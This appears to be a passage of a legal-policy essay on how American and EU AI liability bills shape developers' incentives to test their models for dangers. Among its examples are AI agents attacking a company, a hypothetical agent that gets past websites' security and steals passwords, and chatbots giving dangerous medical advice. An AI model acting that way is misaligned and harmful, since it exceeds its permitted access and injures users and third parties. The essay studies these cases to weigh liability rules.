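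The bill's threshold could give developers another reason not to investigate the harm their models cause. Strict liability would begin at 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. Suppose victims have traced $900 million of property damage in one year to a model, and its developer has a 20% chance of losing a negligence case. The developer expects to pay $180 million. If an internal study traced another $150 million to the model, the total would reach $1.05 billion, and the developer could owe all of it without any proof of negligence. The study would then have raised its expected cost by $870 million. Few developers would ever be so close to the threshold, but a rule without one would avoid the problem.

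The bill deals better with developers that cannot pay. If several frontier developers had helped to build a model, victims could collect full damages from any of them. A developer that published a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years, but only for catastrophes that were reasonably foreseeable. A court would therefore have to decide what the developer should have expected, a question that also arises in negligence cases. The developer couldn't escape liability just by not having thought about a danger, but it would be harder to show that a danger was foreseeable if nobody had studied it.

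Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act in October 2026. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which makes this a strict liability proposal. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) says the draft is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's agents cause harm. Trahan seems to have had in mind victims like Hugging Face, which was attacked by agents it had never bought or used.

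Such a company may have its own records of the attack, but it may need the developer's logs to find out whose agents were responsible. A strictly liable developer would have some reason to keep fewer logs. The draft would therefore work better alongside a duty to keep logs.

A New Jersey bill would apply strict liability to chatbots. Strict liability suits chatbots better than it suits anonymous cyberattacks, because a user's own copy of a conversation can show what the chatbot told them, even if the company chose not to study the risks. Proving that the conversation caused the injury would be harder.

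### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, mixes negligence with strict liability. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. Bexis (2025), writing from the side of companies sued over their products, counts four ways a victim could win: by showing that the developer designed the system carelessly, failed to warn about a danger, broke an explicit promise about the product, or sold something defective and unreasonably dangerous.

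In the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, the definition of "design" matters most for wilful ignorance. It includes testing and auditing the system, so a developer could be negligent just for skipping a sensible test. Shavell showed that this kind of liability gives firms the right incentive to investigate, provided the court can tell which tests were worth running.

The victim must also prove that the carelessness caused the harm. If the developer didn't run a test, the victim must show what the test would have found. A victim who blames the design must usually also show that the developer could have used a safer one. This could be difficult if nobody had researched alternatives, although the bill waives the requirement when a design is "manifestly unreasonable".

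Another provision would let a court infer a defect without knowing exactly what went wrong, if the accident is of a kind that product defects ordinarily cause and other causes don't fully explain it. This would help victims who have no internal documents. The rule is close to the "behavioural malfunction" doctrine that Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt. If a chatbot told a diabetic child to stop taking insulin, the family could rely on the conversation itself as evidence, so the developer would gain little by not studying such answers.

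For a failure to warn, the victim must prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it given the science of the time. Because the second standard, called constructive knowledge, is enough, a developer couldn't defend itself by saying it didn't know of a risk that a standard test would have revealed. But it wouldn't be liable for failing to warn about a danger that no existing method could have uncovered, so this part of the bill would give it little reason to invent new methods.

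The strict liability claim partly fills that gap. A developer would be liable for a dangerous defect even if it had "exercised all possible care". But the victim would still have to show that the product was unreasonably dangerous, and the bill leaves open how courts should decide this. If courts compared the product's risks with its benefits, the claim would work much like negligence. If they asked whether the product was less safe than its users expected, developers would pay more often.

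Victims could also claim for financial losses and emotional distress, which negligence law often leaves out. Contract terms that unreasonably limited the developer's liability would be unenforceable. If the developer were insolvent, the victim could instead sue the business that had deployed its system. A hospital, for example, would then have a good reason to check whether the start-up selling it a diagnostic tool could pay for a serious mistake.

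Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even over harm that had already happened. New liability for past harm compensates victims, but it comes too late to prevent that harm and could discourage developers from studying it. Like the solvent maker with 20 years of exposed workers, a developer that wondered whether last year's chatbot had made some users more depressed would have to weigh the benefit of knowing against the claims those users might bring.

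The text neither mentions punitive damages nor protects test results from discovery. A developer could therefore use its test results to show that it had taken care, but a victim could also use them to show what the developer had learned and how long it took to respond.

### What a developer knows about its agents

Hawley has also worked with Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, on the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main American law against hacking. In early October 2026 Roll Call described the bill as upcoming, but *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced it.

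According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would make a developer liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The operator, meaning the person or business using the agent, would be liable only if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage.

Developers would gain little from ignorance under this rule. Frontier developers already test how well their models can hack and publish many of the results, so a court could reasonably expect a competitor to run similar tests. A small company that adapted someone else's model might have a better excuse, but the excuse would be weak if the original developer had published a warning.

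Operators could gain more than developers by staying ignorant. Suppose a travel company uses an agent to collect prices from other websites, and a supplier offers it a free report on how the agent gets past those sites' security. The company would have the knowledge the bill requires if it read that the agent steals passwords and kept using it, but might not if it never opened the report. The developer would still have to install reasonable safeguards, but the operator decides which websites and accounts the agent can reach. Applying the "should have known" test to operators would remove this advantage.

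Hawley told the Senate hearing that the people who make a product "in a reckless kind of way" should be responsible for the damage. The reported standard for developers is easier for a victim to prove than recklessness, because it covers a company that never noticed a risk it should have noticed. If the final text required recklessness instead, such a company could escape liability.

The stricter "should have known" standard is easier to defend for compensation than for punishment. The bill would expose developers to criminal as well as civil liability, and Murphy said executives might go to prison. A manager could then face prison for honestly overlooking a danger, the result that defenders of knowledge requirements fear most. The bill could avoid this by requiring actual knowledge for prison sentences and keeping the "should have known" test for damages.

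Another group of senators, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, has been negotiating a broader duty, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Under a draft reported in September 2026, developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The senators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether victims could sue a developer that broke the duty.

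Reuters, which revealed the negotiations, said they were about "known major risks". If the duty covered only known risks, a developer could avoid it by not testing. *The Trump America AI Act*, a separate discussion draft from March 2026, uses a better standard. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), it would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. A developer could breach that duty by failing to look for risks.

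Giving the government power to block models would also make voluntary testing less attractive. If a developer expects to earn $500 million from a new model and thinks there is a 5% chance that a test would lead the government to block it, running the test reduces its expected earnings by $25 million, on top of the price of the test. Klobuchar wants the law to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models, so they could not choose to skip testing.

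### Protection for developers that were not reckless

Illinois's SB 3444 covers catastrophes of much the same size as the Future of Life Institute's bill but takes the opposite approach to liability. It would reportedly protect a frontier developer from liability for a catastrophe if the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026, arguing that its approach would reduce the most serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology, and would help to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A developer can't predict everything that millions of users will do with its model, so under strict liability, fear of a ruinous lawsuit might lead it to withhold something useful. This concern is mainly a reason to avoid strict liability. Negligence law already protects a developer that takes reasonable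 care, so this concern doesn't justify protecting a careless one too.

Critics say that such a shield rewards ignorance, because recklessness means consciously disregarding a risk. For example, a model might have a 1% chance of being able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. If it can, the expected harm is $2 billion, so the average harm from releasing it untested is $20 million. A $2 million test would show whether it can, and a $30 million filter would remove the danger. Testing every such model and adding the filter when needed would cost an average of $2.3 million per model.

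Under a negligence rule based on what the developer should have known, the developer would test, because otherwise it would expect to pay $20 million. Under the Illinois bill, a developer that found the danger and released the model without the filter would almost certainly be reckless. A developer that never tested might owe nothing, and would save $2.3 million.

However, a person can be reckless without being sure of the danger. A developer that knew about the 1% chance and how many people could die might be reckless to skip a cheap test. That would depend largely on whether a court considered a 1% chance substantial when the possible harm was so large. Developers have also written publicly about biological weapons for years, so they could hardly claim never to have thought of them. The charge is therefore most convincing for dangers that nobody has named yet, because a developer that does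 less to look for those will also be less worried about them.

The duty to publish safety reports might encourage testing, depending on what the reports must contain. A developer that could choose its own tests could leave out any it preferred not to run. If the law listed the tests, the developer would have to run them to keep its protection from liability.

Even then, the bill could leave victims uncompensated when a developer knew about a danger. A developer that ran every test, found a moderate danger and installed a cheap, unreliable filter might be careless but not reckless, in which case it would owe victims nothing.

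A federal bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, would create a similar shield for AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use. Lummis argues that licensed professionals are ultimately responsible for the advice they give. The shield would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and the bill would not apply to self-driving vehicles, NBC News reports. The version Lummis introduced in June 2025 would require a developer to publish technical information about its model, including known failures, and update it after discovering new ones.

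A doctor can check whether one answer makes sense for one patient, but can't easily discover, as the developer can, that a model gives bad advice to one patient in a thousand. Yet under this bill the list of known failures grows only if the developer looks for them, and a longer list is less attractive to customers. The shield would work better if it required particular tests as well as disclosure of their results.

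### Certificates that help in court

Connecticut is piloting another approach, in which certification can help a developer defend itself in court. This is meant to give developers a financial reason to look for dangers. Suppose a developer faces $100 million in claims and has a 30% chance of being found negligent, which a certificate would reduce to 10%. The certificate would cut its expected payment from $30 million to $10 million, so it would spend up to $20 million on the tests needed to get one.

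But the developer gains from the certificate even if the tests are poor. If it could choose its certifier, it would want the one most likely to approve its model, and certifiers that needed the business might approve models too easily. The government could reduce this problem by checking the certifiers' work and removing those that passed unsafe models, but it would need some of the expertise it hoped to get from them.

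Whether developers keep looking for dangers also depends on the certificate's legal effect. If the certificate is only evidence of care, a jury can still ask whether the developer ignored something the certifier missed. A complete defence gives the developer more certainty but removes most of its reason to keep looking after it has passed. Cancelling certificates whenever a developer discovered a new danger could make this worse, because the safest way to keep a certificate would be not to look. Requiring new tests on a fixed schedule, and letting developers keep their certificates if they fix what they find, would avoid this.

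### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires disclosure but gives people harmed by AI no new right to sue. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. They must also report on the risks of new models and tell the state about certain serious incidents, normally within 15 days of discovering them. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

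Each developer writes its own plan, so the easiest way to avoid breaking a promise to run a difficult test is to leave the test out. But the plan is public, and the omission is easier to notice when competitors have promised to run the test. A victim in an ordinary negligence case could also use these plans to compare what the developer did with what it had promised, or with what its competitors considered necessary.

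The duty to report incidents depends partly on what a developer discovers, so a developer with poor monitoring will have less to report. The law that requires chemical companies to report evidence of danger has the same problem. SB 53 reduces it by requiring large developers to explain how they look for catastrophic risks and to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. A developer can't stay silent under those requirements, but a superficial assessment can satisfy them.

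The fines are small compared with what a bad result could cost a developer. In the earlier example of criminals who may have used a developer's model, an internal study raised a strictly liable developer's expected payment by $60 million, so a $1 million fine for skipping a promised study would not change its decision. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it can't make a developer disclose a result that it never produced.

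### The European Union's new directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will soon strengthen the position of victims in Europe. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI, counts as a product, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. National governments have to put the directive into their own law, so its effects will take time to appear and may vary between countries.

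Under the directive, a victim must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to prove that the developer was negligent or knew about the defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and courts can consider a system's ability to keep learning after it is sold. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Only individuals can claim, so a hacked company would have to sue under another law.

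The directive also makes it easier for victims to get evidence, which matters because many European countries have nothing like American discovery. Once a victim has shown that a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, so a developer can't gain by withholding its test results.

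If a developer never ran the tests, a court can make it gather and organise the information it has, but can't order it to disclose results that don't exist. The presumption punishes a developer for hiding what it knows, but still leaves it a reason not to run the tests.

Other presumptions partly make up for this. The court must presume a defect if the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. It must presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a victim can get a presumption by showing that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, and good test results may be its best evidence.

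An app that advises patients on medicines might, after an update, recommend ten times the normal dose and injure a patient. Screenshots may be enough to show an obvious malfunction, and a developer that had run no tests would have little evidence to rebut them. But if the app had slightly raised thousands of patients' risk of heart disease, no single conversation would look wrong. A patient would first have to show that a defect was likely, which might require the study that the developer had never done.

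Safety rules could close some of this gap. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to reduce serious risks. If courts treat those duties as mandatory product safety requirements, they could presume that a model was defective when its developer skipped an evaluation. It is unclear whether courts will do so, because the duties concern large risks to society more than injuries to individual users.

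The new directive keeps the development-risk defence, which protects a company if science could not have revealed the defect. The company's own ignorance is not enough. In 1997 the European Court of Justice ruled that the same defence in the old law depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, whatever the practice in the company's industry. An unpublished study in a competitor's files presumably wouldn't count. When a few developers do most of the research on a danger, each can therefore protect the others by publishing less.

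The defence is narrower for a model that the developer keeps on its own computers. A company must keep up with science for as long as it controls the product, which can include the period when it supplies updates. If, a year after a chatbot's launch, researchers discover a way to detect dangerous advice, the developer cannot rely on what was known at launch. A developer that publishes its weights and supplies no updates may lose control much earlier. This could make publishing the weights slightly more attractive, even if doing so made the model harder to fix.

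Governments can also disallow the defence in some circumstances. Finland and Luxembourg did so under the old directive, so their producers were liable even for defects nobody could have discovered. Those countries are too small to influence much research on their own, but a larger country might.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It was based on fault and would have helped victims whom the product rules leave out, such as a company or a job applicant harmed by an AI system. If a victim proved that someone had been careless and that the carelessness had probably influenced what the system did, the court could have presumed that the carelessness caused it. This would have eased a problem Weil identified, that victims can rarely prove what an extra month of testing would have prevented. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it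 saw no prospect of agreement, leaving those victims to rely on national law.

### Making ignorance expensive

Most of these rules try to stop developers from benefiting from ignorance. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan goes further and proposes that legislatures allow extra damages against developers that fail to investigate risks or to hire independent evaluators. This would reverse the usual rule for punitive damages, under which a developer that knows more may pay more.

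The extra damages might have to be large. In the example where criminals may have used a developer's model, a strictly liable developer expected to pay $20 million if it stayed ignorant and $80 million if it did an internal study. Courts would have to more than quadruple the damages against an ignorant developer for it to prefer the study. Under negligence, where the study could also help show that the developer had been careful, it expected to pay $10 million if it stayed ignorant and $20 million if it did the study, so more than doubling the damages would be enough.

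The required multiple rises quickly as evidence becomes scarcer. If victims had a 2% chance of proving their case without the study, instead of 20%, a strictly liable developer would expect to pay $2 million if it stayed ignorant, and courts would have to multiply its damages by more than 40. A jury might reasonably hesitate to impose that multiple on a developer whose model may not have caused the harm. Extra damages are therefore most useful where victims have a fair chance of winning without the developer's help.

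A court would also have to decide which investigations to expect from a developer. A developer can't study every way in which a model might hurt someone, and after an accident the need for the missing study will seem obvious. A requirement to use independent evaluators is easier to check, because a court can see whether the developer hired any and what access it gave them. Outsiders are also less likely than employees to soften a report to please the company's lawyers. But they may still depend on the developer for fees and future access, so a court would have to distinguish a serious evaluation from a token one.

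Multiplying damages would not influence a developer that could not pay the original amount. A developer with $5 billion of assets would lose everything in a $200 billion disaster, whether the court awarded that amount or four times as much. For harms of that size, there is a stronger case for another of Ramakrishnan's proposals, that lawmakers set testing duties in advance.

A regulator can enforce a testing duty before anyone is hurt, so nobody has to prove what caused an injury. It can also keep an untested model off the market, which matters even to a developer with few assets. Because competitors must run the same tests, a careful developer doesn't fall behind by delaying its launch to test. American drug and pesticide makers, which had to test before selling, knew much more about their products than makers of ordinary industrial chemicals did.

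The chemical laws also show how a testing duty can fail. For decades, the Environmental Protection Agency could not require tests of a chemical until it had some evidence about it. A law on AI would have to require basic tests without waiting for evidence. It would also need regular revision, because a list of tests written for chatbots could miss the main dangers of agents. Extra damages for failing to investigate could cover some of the dangers the list missed, since they would apply to any danger that a reasonable developer would have studied.

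Compulsory tests would still produce evidence that victims could use, so developers would have a reason to argue for easy tests and for control over how they are run. Stan reports that the main dispute in the Senate negotiations over a duty of care was about who would run the safety tests.
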